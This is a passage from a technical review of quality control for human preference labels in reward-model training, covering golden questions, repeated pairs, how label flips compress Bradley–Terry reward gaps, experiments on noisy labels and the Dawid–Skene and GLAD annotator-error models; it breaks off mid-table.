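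| Check | Factor k | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a certain answer | 1 | 29 |
| Same pair shown twice; attentive annotators change their answer 1% of the time | 0.98 | About 60 |
| Same pair shown twice; attentive annotators change their answer 12% of the time | 0.76 | About 240 |
| Responses from two models; attentive users prefer the better model 98% of the time | 0.96 | About 65 |
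| Responses from two models; attentive users prefer the better model 74% of the time | 0.48 | About 950 |
| Comparison with one expert's label, on pairs with a gap of 1.65 | 0.46 | About 1,060 |

Quality control usually compares annotators with an expert, but this method performs worst because even the expert's label is nearly random when the two responses are close in quality.

### Golden questions

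A golden question is a comparison with a known answer that the developer mixes in among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers two models of the annotator. One is the coin-tossing model, with parameter η. The other multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's sharpness, a number between 0 and 1. In either model, the developer finds the parameter value that makes the annotator's answers to the golden questions most probable, and pays a bonus if that estimate passes a test. For the coin-tossing model and golden questions whose answers are beyond doubt, the estimate of η is twice the share of correct answers minus one.

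Their main theorem concerns how annotators respond to the bonus. If an annotator's effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. But a longer, more precise test also lets annotators reduce their effort until they are just above the passing mark, so some still fail by bad luck. The variance of the verdict therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Liu, Wang and colleagues find that paying in proportion to the share of checks passed is better. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

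Golden questions need answers that are known with certainty, and they should look like the other questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues find candidates by running a reward model over the data and keeping the pairs it is most confident about. On most of six preference datasets, the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence had more than 90% agreement between the reward model and the recorded preferences. But if the reward model has learned to favour longer responses, it will be confident about pairs where one response is much longer, and annotators with the same bias will pass.

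They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, seven ordinary and two golden, for a bonus worth half the base payment. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. For the others, the golden questions included an instruction to pick a particular response, as attention checks in surveys often do.

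| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary questions, passed both | Accuracy on ordinary questions, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Carries an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between participants who passed and those who failed was 11 points with disguised questions and 7 points with instructed ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised questions identify good annotators better, which is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. The standard error of the four-point difference would be about five points even if half the participants had failed in each condition, the split that would give the most precise comparison.

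The people who failed also did much better than chance on the ordinary questions, answering more than 80% correctly, so discarding all their work would throw away mostly correct labels. Two questions are very few, because someone guessing at random would pass both a quarter of the time. For real use, the paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred.

Golden questions with near-certain answers are also limited, since they detect carelessness well but barely detect poor judgement. The reward model trained on this dataset gave the right answer to each golden question a probability above 0.9999, which means a reward gap of more than 9. An annotator with a sharpness of 0.5 would answer such a question correctly 99% of the time, despite doing little better than chance on close pairs.

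### Repeated pairs

Showing annotators some pairs twice requires neither an expert nor a known answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an attentive annotator gives the same answer both times with probability 1 − δ/2, while a careless one does so half the time. The probability of a consistent answer is then

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

The test compares the share of consistent answers with what a good and a poor annotator would produce.

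They compare this with having an expert check the labels. Using estimated preference probabilities for four datasets, they calculate a lower limit on the error of any expert-based test, even if the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. On three of the datasets, reducing the error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, needed far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford several hundred expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling.

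In their simulations, repeated pairs did better than this limit over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which most pairs are close. How close the pairs are doesn't affect the repeat test as long as δ stays small.

Whether δ is small depends on where the choice noise comes from. If people have stable but differing tastes, each will repeat their answer even on a pair that splits the population evenly. But if the Bradley–Terry model describes a single person's uncertainty, and that person decides afresh each time, an attentive annotator will give the same answer twice on only 73% of pairs with a gap of 1.65. Then δ = 0.54, and a repeat label from the same annotator is no more informative than a label from a second annotator.

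Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed values of δ and did not have anyone label the same pairs twice. Their analysis of payments used 0.02 as its main setting, and a sensitivity test went up to 0.20. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reversed their own preference on 12% of pairs, which would imply a δ of 0.24 if they were fully attentive. However, the change of question format between their two sessions probably caused some of the reversals.

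The consistency rate alone cannot separate η from δ, because it depends only on the product η(1 − δ). An annotator who is consistent 88% of the time may be fully attentive with δ = 0.24, or perfectly stable (δ = 0) and attentive only 76% of the time. Two labels from different people also confound error with closeness. Repeated labels can still be used to rank annotators who see similar pairs, if δ is about the same for all of them.

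Repeats also miss systematic carelessness. Someone who always clicks the first response gives the same label both times if the order stays the same. Swapping the order on the second showing would catch this, but no repeat would catch someone who always picks the longer response.

### Users who compare two models

Chatbots sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. The users know what they wanted, but they aren't paid to be careful. Because they write their own prompts, the developer can't plant golden questions or ask them to judge the same pair again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests generating the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is known to be better. Attentive users will choose A's response more often than careless users will.

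Let μ be the probability that an attentive user prefers A's response, averaged over prompts. User j, with attentiveness η_j, then chooses A with probability

½ + η_j(μ − ½).

A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive only 20% of the time with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest engineers or experts could estimate it by labelling a few tens of comparisons. Their estimator uses the EM algorithm to learn how attentiveness varies across users, then computes a probability distribution for each user's η_j. The developer keeps the labels of users who are probably attentive enough.

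To test this, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each. When attentive, a user picked the response that a reward model scored higher. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, using either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, for a population with an average η of 0.75. In the last column, the filter used users' true attentiveness, which a real developer would not know.

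| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality and had no effect when they were the same, as the formula predicts. It also improved results by one to six points with other prompts and another population of users. Cai and Li found that stricter filtering works better when more users are careless, until too little data remains.

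These users followed the behavioural model exactly, so the experiment shows that the estimator works if the model is right. It doesn't test whether real users behave this way. When everyone makes the same number of choices, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose model A. This ranking doesn't require knowing μ, but it does require that attentive users all favour A equally often.

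That assumption fails for a user whose prompts are easy for both models. If such a user is fully attentive but prefers A only 60% of the time, and μ is 0.74 for everyone else, their estimated attentiveness will tend towards about 0.42. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. That would help with differences in prompts, but less with differences in taste. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers looks just like one who clicks at random, and a filter that keeps the top 80% may well remove both.

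## What do wrong labels do to the estimated rewards?

If annotators flip some labels and the developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the estimated reward gaps are too small, and the largest gaps shrink the most. With enough labels on every pair, the better response still gets the higher estimated reward. Real reward models are trained on far fewer labels per pair, so flips can also change the order.

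### How flips compress the gaps

Take one pair with a true gap of Δ and a very large number of labels, each flipped with probability ε, where ε is below one half. The first response receives a share

P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

of the labels. The Bradley–Terry model contains no ε, so it can match this share only by choosing the gap Δ̂ for which σ(Δ̂) = P. The estimate is therefore

Δ̂ = logit(P) = log(P/(1 − P)).

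If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, annotators who never flip a label will favour the first response 88.1% of the time. At a flip rate of 20%, that share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 72.9%, and the estimated gap is 0.99. More labels reduce the standard error, but the estimate stays near 0.99 because the standard error doesn't include the bias from flipped labels.

| True gap | Estimate, ε = 0.1 | Estimate, ε = 0.2 | Estimate, ε = 0.3 |
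|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The estimated reward gap has an upper limit because P never rises above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, the limit is logit(0.8) = 1.39, even if one response is perfect and the other is gibberish.

For small gaps the compression is simpler. The slope of the estimate with respect to the true gap is

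(1 − 2ε) · σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / (P(1 − P)).

At Δ = 0, σ(Δ) and P both equal one half, so the fraction cancels and the slope is 1 − 2ε. With a flip rate of 20%, the estimated gap is therefore about 60% of the true gap when the true gap is small, but it is only 33% when the true gap is 4.

A flip rate below one half never reverses a majority, and P still rises whenever Δ does. If the developer estimates the reward gap for every pair freely and has plenty of labels, the better response always gets the higher reward, and a larger true gap always gets a larger estimate.

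### Why harm arises all the same

Developers never have plenty of labels for every pair, and flips increase the number needed to see which response is ahead because they bring each vote closer to a tie. With a gap of 0.5, a 95% chance that the majority favours the better response takes about 40 labels without flips and about 120 with ε = 0.2. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains agents from comparisons alone, similarly proves that uniform flips multiply the average training update by 1 − 2ε but do not reduce the variance that each label contributes. Choice noise also seems to raise the amount of data needed. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added it to the labels, the predicted trend still held but the fit was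 looser, which the paper tentatively attributes to too few comparisons.

Most pairs have only one label. If the reward gap for such a pair is fitted freely, it becomes infinite in favour of the response labelled as better. A network flexible enough to memorize its training data can move towards this solution, and it will then rank pairs with flipped labels the wrong way round with great confidence. Training for only one or two passes over the data limits memorization. Sharing network weights across similar responses also limits it, because correct labels on some pairs can outweigh a wrong label on another.

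But sharing weights has a drawback, because a reward function must give each response a single number, and compressed gaps don't add up the way true gaps do. Suppose responses A, B, C and D to one prompt have rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. Annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, flipping 20% of labels. The gap of 4 between A and D shrinks to 1.32. The gaps of 1.5 between B and C and between C and D shrink only to 0.80 each, which puts B 1.61 above D (summed before rounding). The fitted model therefore ranks B above A, however many labels it has. Direct comparisons of A with B would counteract this error, but preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, and only the reward model connects them.

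The damage can be worse when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) describes a dataset, constructed by Long and Servedio, that a linear score can classify perfectly. Once labels are flipped at any rate above zero, the best-fitting linear score does no better than random guessing. The result covers the logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss when rewards are linear. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) points out that a sufficiently rich class of functions avoids the problem, just as fitting each pair freely preserves the order. Neural reward models are much richer than linear scores, so Long and Servedio's worst-case example does not predict how they will behave.

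Flip rates that vary between annotators do no extra harm if the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random. One annotator who never flips and another who flips 40% of labels produce the same average share of flipped labels as two who each flip 20%. A flip rate that depends on what the annotator is judging does more harm. Say annotators flip 30% of labels on pairs that differ in factual accuracy, because checking facts is hard, but only 5% on pairs that differ in tone. A true accuracy gap of 2 is then estimated as 0.63, and a true tone gap of 1 as 0.89. If the reward simply adds the two qualities, a response that is better by 2 on accuracy and worse by 1 on tone should score 1 higher, but the fitted model scores it 0.26 lower. Similarly, if annotators flip more labels on medical questions than on poems, an equal improvement will earn less reward in medicine.

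The last stage of training uses the size of a reward gap as well as its sign. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce either of two responses with a true gap of 4, and the penalty weight β is 1. A model tuned on the true rewards would produce the better response 98% of the time, but one tuned on the compressed gap of 1.32 would do so only 79% of the time. Reducing β to 0.33 would restore the 98% rate for this pair, but it would also make a true gap of 0.5, which the reward model estimates as 0.30, act like a gap of 0.90. No single β undoes the compression, because small and large gaps shrink by different factors.

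### Experiments from 2024

Two papers from 2024 measured how well ordinary training works when some labels are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and counted any label that contradicted them as wrong. They used DPO to tune a 770-million-parameter T5 model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with between 5% and 50% of labels wrong. They then used the reward model to measure how often the tuned model's responses beat those of the starting model.

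The win rate fell faster as the share of wrong labels rose. Each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered it by less than ten points when the share was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points above 40%. The amount of data needed also grows faster at higher flip rates, from 1.6 times what clean labels would require at a flip rate of 10% to 25 times at 40%. With 45% of labels wrong, the tuned model still beat its starting point more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse.

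Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: uniform flips, Bradley–Terry choice noise with an adjustable temperature, and random errors added to the rewards themselves. At the same share of wrong labels, all three did about the same harm. But that share isn't comparable to the flip rate ε, because it includes choice noise. On the Anthropic data, a temperature of 1.06 made 30% of labels wrong. So if an annotator followed the standard Bradley–Terry model, with a temperature of 1 and no flips, almost 30% of their labels would have counted as wrong.

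Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, studied reward models instead of tuned language models. They randomly flipped labels in four public datasets (Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF) and trained four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. On the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy changed little until 40% of labels were flipped.

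Shen and colleagues describe the datasets as extremely noise invariant, but measuring the loss as a percentage of the original accuracy makes it look small, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, a reward model that scores 70% when trained on the original labels would score 63% if it kept 90% of that accuracy, losing about a third of its lead over guessing. The worst case was the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which kept 79% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. If it had started at 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, not much better than guessing. The chat version of the same model kept 93%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

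Their explanation for the stable accuracy agrees with the derivation above. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the same side of it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction is on, so it barely changed.

Models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS moved faster towards 50% than the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more errors to begin with. They also show that it contains many pairs of very similar responses, so small true gaps between responses could be part of the reason.

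They also found that flipping labels improved calibration, an apparent benefit. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where it gives its choice an 80% probability. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct choices. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, this error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

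Compression helps explain this if the original model was overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its preferred response on pairs where it is right 80% of the time. Flipping 20% of its training labels would lower the 95% to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77%, which shrinks the error from 15 points to 3 if accuracy stays the same. If the model had been well calibrated at the start, the same flips would have made it underconfident and increased the error. The improvement therefore comes from two errors partly cancelling, not from the model learning more about which responses are better. Shen and colleagues note that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which in their test means giving every pair 50%.

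### Experiments from 2026

More recent experiments measured the gaps directly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), for one pass over the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. DeBERTa's accuracy on 8,552 unswapped test pairs fell by only 0.9 points at a swap rate of 10% and 4.5 points at 30%, but it dropped to chance at 50%.

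The average margin, meaning the estimated gap in favour of the response that annotators chose, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halves at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The derivation above predicts that gaps near zero halve at a flip rate of 25%, a gap of 2 at about 20% and a gap of 4 at about 10%. DeBERTa's figure falls within this range and Gemma's is above it. But Wu tested no swap rate between 30% and 50%, so the Gemma figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

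Rankings also changed while accuracy stayed stable. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Some pairs must have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so that most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy score. The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At a swap rate of 50%, the model still tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, so this tendency must come from the network or its training, not from the annotators.

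Wu then tested whether the damage carries over to the choice of responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on swapped labels picked the one it scored highest. This method, called best-of-N, uses only the ranking, so compression alone would not affect it. According to the reward model trained on the original labels, the selected responses still got worse as the swap rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than a random pick. Yet each damaged reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

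Comparing small and large datasets shows how much of the harm from wrong labels is due to limited data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports results for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on data from the Unified-Feedback collection, with and without 25% of the labels flipped.

| Model and training pairs | Accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs: original labels → 25% flipped | Accuracy on RewardBench: original labels → 25% flipped |
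|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8% → 66.0% | 64.5% → 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1% → 69.5% | 68.2% → 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5% → 71.2% | 75.7% → 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6% → 74.5% | 77.5% → 76.4% |

Ten times as much data cut the points lost to flipped labels on RewardBench from 3.4 to 0.9 for the first model and from 8.2 to 1.1 for the second. The extra data helped much less on new pairs from the training source. On a smaller test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the second model lost more to flips with the large dataset (4.5 points) than with the small one (1.8 points).

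*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a language model trained with DPO on flipped labels with one trained on clean labels. If the flips had no effect, each model would win about half the time. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%. Gao and colleagues reported a better-looking result at similar flip rates, but they compared their models with an untuned starting point, which is easier to beat. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also tests corrected losses on the flipped labels.

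### How artificial flips differ from real errors

In most of these experiments, every label had the same chance of being flipped. Real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so the simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) follow the sharpness model instead.

The choice of remedy depends on whether errors are uniform or concentrated in close pairs. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs in which the better response had at least an 80% probability of being preferred. This discarded more than half the data, yet it improved the tuned model at every noise rate when errors were concentrated in close pairs. It did not help against uniform flips, because the remaining pairs were just as likely to be flipped. The test also favored the filter, which used the same reward model that defined the correct labels.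 A remedy that works on artificial flips may fail on real errors, and one that fails on artificial flips may work on real errors.

Errors on close pairs can do serious damage. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves that if the error rate falls as the gap grows, and stays below one half at every gap, the average update still points in the right direction and clear pairs keep almost their full weight. Wu broke the second condition by reversing every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. A bias shared by all annotators can have a similar effect. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, which is harder to explain, since it should teach the model the wrong order where quality differs most. These results come from one dataset and need repeating.

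Software can cause errors that are nothing like random flips. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Annotators may not notice wrong labels even in their own work. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the screen showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected in only 9% of those cases.

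Experimenters usually leave the test labels unchanged, but those contain errors too. Wu puts the existing error rate in HH-RLHF at 10% to 15%. If 12% of test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly will score only 69%, and any loss of accuracy will look about a quarter smaller than it is.

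## How does the Dawid–Skene model estimate each annotator's errors?

Comparing three annotators two at a time gives an accuracy for each, provided they err equally often in both directions. The Dawid–Skene model does not require that condition and also works with more than three annotators. It estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, and the probability that the first response in each pair is better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, which contain errors and have no known true answers to check them against.

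### Latent labels and confusion matrices

The model assumes that every pair has a correct answer, the latent label t. A class prior p_t gives the share of pairs with each latent label. Annotator j then records label k with a probability that depends only on t:

C_j(t, k) = P(annotator j records k | latent label t)

These probabilities form the annotator's confusion matrix. Someone who leans towards whichever response comes first might have this one:

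| Better response | Records "first" | Records "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A flip rate ε is the special case in which both kinds of error have probability ε. The biases that the matrix can show depend on how the analyst codes the labels. If the analyst codes each label as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "first" or "second", the matrix will show a bias based on length but not one based on position.

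The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the latent label is fixed, one annotator's error says nothing about another's. The probability of all the labels y_ij on pair i is then a product over annotators, summed over the possible latent labels:

P(labels on pair i) = Σ_t p_t Π_j C_j(t, y_ij)

The log-likelihood sums the logarithms of these probabilities over all pairs. The product for each pair can include only the annotators who labelled it, so no annotator has to label every pair. The user's guide to Stan, a programming language for statistics, calls this extension relatively straightforward.

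If the analyst knows p and the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each latent label:

γ_i(t) = p_t Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / P(labels on pair i)

Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers response A, while two others, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, prefer B. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be better. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if B is. The posterior for A is therefore 0.054/0.110 = 0.49, so B is only slightly more likely to be better despite its 2–1 majority.

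Each vote's weight is the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy, log(a/(1 − a)), so A scores 2.197 and B scores 1.386 + 0.847 = 2.233. Adding up the accuracies instead would favour B by 1.5 to 0.9. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* compares such rules on simulated data with three, five or seven votes per item.

 

In that 2026 paper, Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. A reliability-weighted vote gave the same results as majority vote when each item had three votes. Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote shrank to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators made one kind of error more often than the other. The simulated annotators erred independently, as the model assumes, so these figures are close to the best one can expect.

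### One round of the EM algorithm

The analyst knows neither the latent labels nor the confusion matrices. If the labels were known, the analyst could calculate each matrix by counting, and if the matrices were known, the analyst could infer the labels using Bayes' rule. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm therefore starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices.

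- The E-step computes the posterior γ_i(t) for every pair from the current matrices and prior.
- The M-step recounts each matrix, with every pair contributing to each latent label in proportion to its posterior. C_j(t, k) becomes the sum of γ_i(t) over the pairs that annotator j labelled k, divided by the sum over all pairs that j labelled. The new prior p_t is the average of γ_i(t).

Take six pairs and three annotators, and use the share of votes for A as the first guess at the posterior:

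| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Starting guess for A | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The starting guesses add up to 3, so the prior for A is 3/6 = 0.5. Annotator 1 chose A on pairs 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose guesses add up to 2.67, so the M-step puts this annotator's chance of recording A when A is better at 2.67/3 = 8/9. The other entries follow in the same way:

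| | Records A when A is better | Records B when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| Annotator 2 | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| Annotator 3 | 4/9 | 7/9 |

The E-step then produces the last column of the first table. For pair 6, the votes have probability 8/9 × 2/9 × 5/9 if A is better and 4/9 × 7/9 × 7/9 if B is better, so the posterior probability that A is better is 80/276 = 0.29.

Pairs 5 and 6 both had two votes for B, but the posterior for A is now 0.10 on one and 0.29 on the other. Annotator 1 rarely chooses B, so their B vote is five times as likely when B is better as when A is. For annotator 3, who chooses B most of the time, the ratio is only 1.4. A single accuracy score per annotator could not represent this difference.

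### Bad starting points and annotators with few labels

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". It may still stop at a solution that isn't the best one. If each starting matrix has two identical rows, the votes don't affect the posteriors, which all equal the prior, and the algorithm stays at that point.

Like the agreement rates of three annotators, the likelihood has a mirror-image solution in which good annotators look bad. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) rules it out by requiring every annotator to do better than guessing. This requirement works if nobody is adversarial, but it misrepresents an annotator who has misread the instructions and answers backwards. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring AI systems from human ratings, instead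 starts EM from the majority votes and from matrices in which every annotator is almost always right.

Annotators with few labels cause another problem. If someone chose A on all three of the pairs where A was better, the M-step concludes that this person never chooses B on such pairs. A single B from them would then reduce the posterior for A to zero, even if ten reliable annotators chose A. A Dirichlet prior prevents this by adding imaginary labels to the counts. Bonagiri and colleagues use the update

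C_j(t, k) = (N_j(t, k) + α − 1) / (N_j(t) + K(α − 1)),

where N_j(t, k) is the posterior-weighted count from the M-step, N_j(t) is its total over all k, K is the number of possible labels and α sets the strength of the prior. With α = 2 and two possible labels, the annotator with three correct answers out of three gets an estimate of 4/5 instead of 1. For someone with 300 out of 300, the estimate is 301/302. This prior pulls people towards random guessing, so an analyst who expects competent annotators would add more of the imaginary labels to the correct cells. Random-effects models, which can also put annotator terms inside the reward model, learn the size of the pull from the data.

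### Why difficulty matters

In the Dawid–Skene model, an annotator has the same chance of error on every pair with the same latent label. When some pairs are harder than others, errors are correlated across annotators, and the posteriors over the latent labels become too confident.

In the earlier example, three careful annotators label a dataset in which half the pairs have a reward gap of 4 and the rest have almost none. Dawid–Skene estimates each annotator's accuracy at 84%, the same overestimate as the pairwise formula, and therefore gives a 2–1 majority an 84% chance of being right. The majority is actually right only 53% of the time, because about 93% of the 2–1 votes come from the nearly tied pairs. No test of fit could reveal the mistake, because with three annotators the model reproduces the votes exactly.

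GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, adds the missing term. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set the probability that labeller j is right about item i at

P(correct) = σ(a_j b_i),

where a_j is the labeller's ability and b_i, which is always positive, is the item's ease. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative one means answering backwards. EM estimates both along with the latent labels. For preference labels this is the sharpness model in another form, with a_j as the annotator's sharpness and b_i as the size of the reward gap. It also has the same ambiguity of scale, which Whitehill and colleagues settle with priors centred on 1 for ability and for the logarithm of ease.

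They tested whether the extra term helped on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 labellers. Every labeller was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper describes 25 good labellers for every bad one, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with such a group, so there were probably 25 bad labellers for every good one.

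Measured by log-odds, a good labeller's vote on a hard image should count as much as 18 votes from bad labellers. Dawid–Skene counts it as much as only three, because it averages each person's accuracy over easy and hard images, which gives 97.5% for a good labeller and 77% for a bad one.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on real data by asking 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD agreed with certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues did not report a Dawid–Skene result for this task. The workers supplied 3,572 labels, or about 22 per photograph. Preference datasets rarely have more than four or five labels per pair, so an estimate of a pair's difficulty would depend heavily on the prior.

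Han and colleagues checked whether Dawid–Skene could have produced two real datasets. They simulated new labels from the fitted model and compared the distribution of votes per item with the real one. For five dentists who looked for early tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays, the model predicted too many split votes and failed the check (p < 0.001). It passed when they added a difficulty term for each X-ray (p = 0.22). On the second dataset, in which nearly 200 online workers judged whether one sentence implied another, none of their 18 models fitted the votes well, and Dawid–Skene predicted left-out data slightly better without a difficulty term than with one. Difficulty seems to be a common reason for poor fit, but not the only one.

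### Dawid–Skene in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), reduces each annotation to one of three labels (first response better, second response better or tie), so each annotator has a three-by-three confusion matrix. RGPO estimates these matrices using EM without a Dirichlet prior and assigns each pair its most probable latent label. It then removes pairs whose most probable label is a tie from the training data.

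RGPO also gives each annotator a reliability score q_j, the average of the three diagonal entries of the matrix. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes this as the conventional way to score annotators with Dawid–Skene. The scores then determine how much each pair counts in training. Leaving out tie votes, RGPO computes the reliability-weighted share P of votes for the first response and the entropy of that share, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

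H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The pair's loss, for example the DPO loss −log σ(m), gets the weight

w = ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1),

with λ = 1 by default.

Huang and colleagues used the helpfulness labels from two datasets:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,461 | 11,824 |
| Annotators in the model | 227 | 6 label positions |
| Mean reliability | 0.646 | 0.617 |
| Ties under an unweighted vote | 12.3% | 11.7% |
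| Ties inferred by RGPO | 29.0% | 31.9% |

A mean reliability of 0.65 is about twice the 0.33 that random guessing among three labels would score. Avoiding ties lowers the score, so an annotator who is always right when one response is better but never calls a tie scores only 0.67. Some MultiPref annotators scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to their having labelled few pairs. A Dirichlet prior would have made these estimates less erratic.

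They trained two language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the DPO, SimPO and IPO losses. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model, while IPO pulls each margin towards a fixed value. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, first with ordinary voting and then with RGPO. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the advantage of long answers.

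| Data and model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
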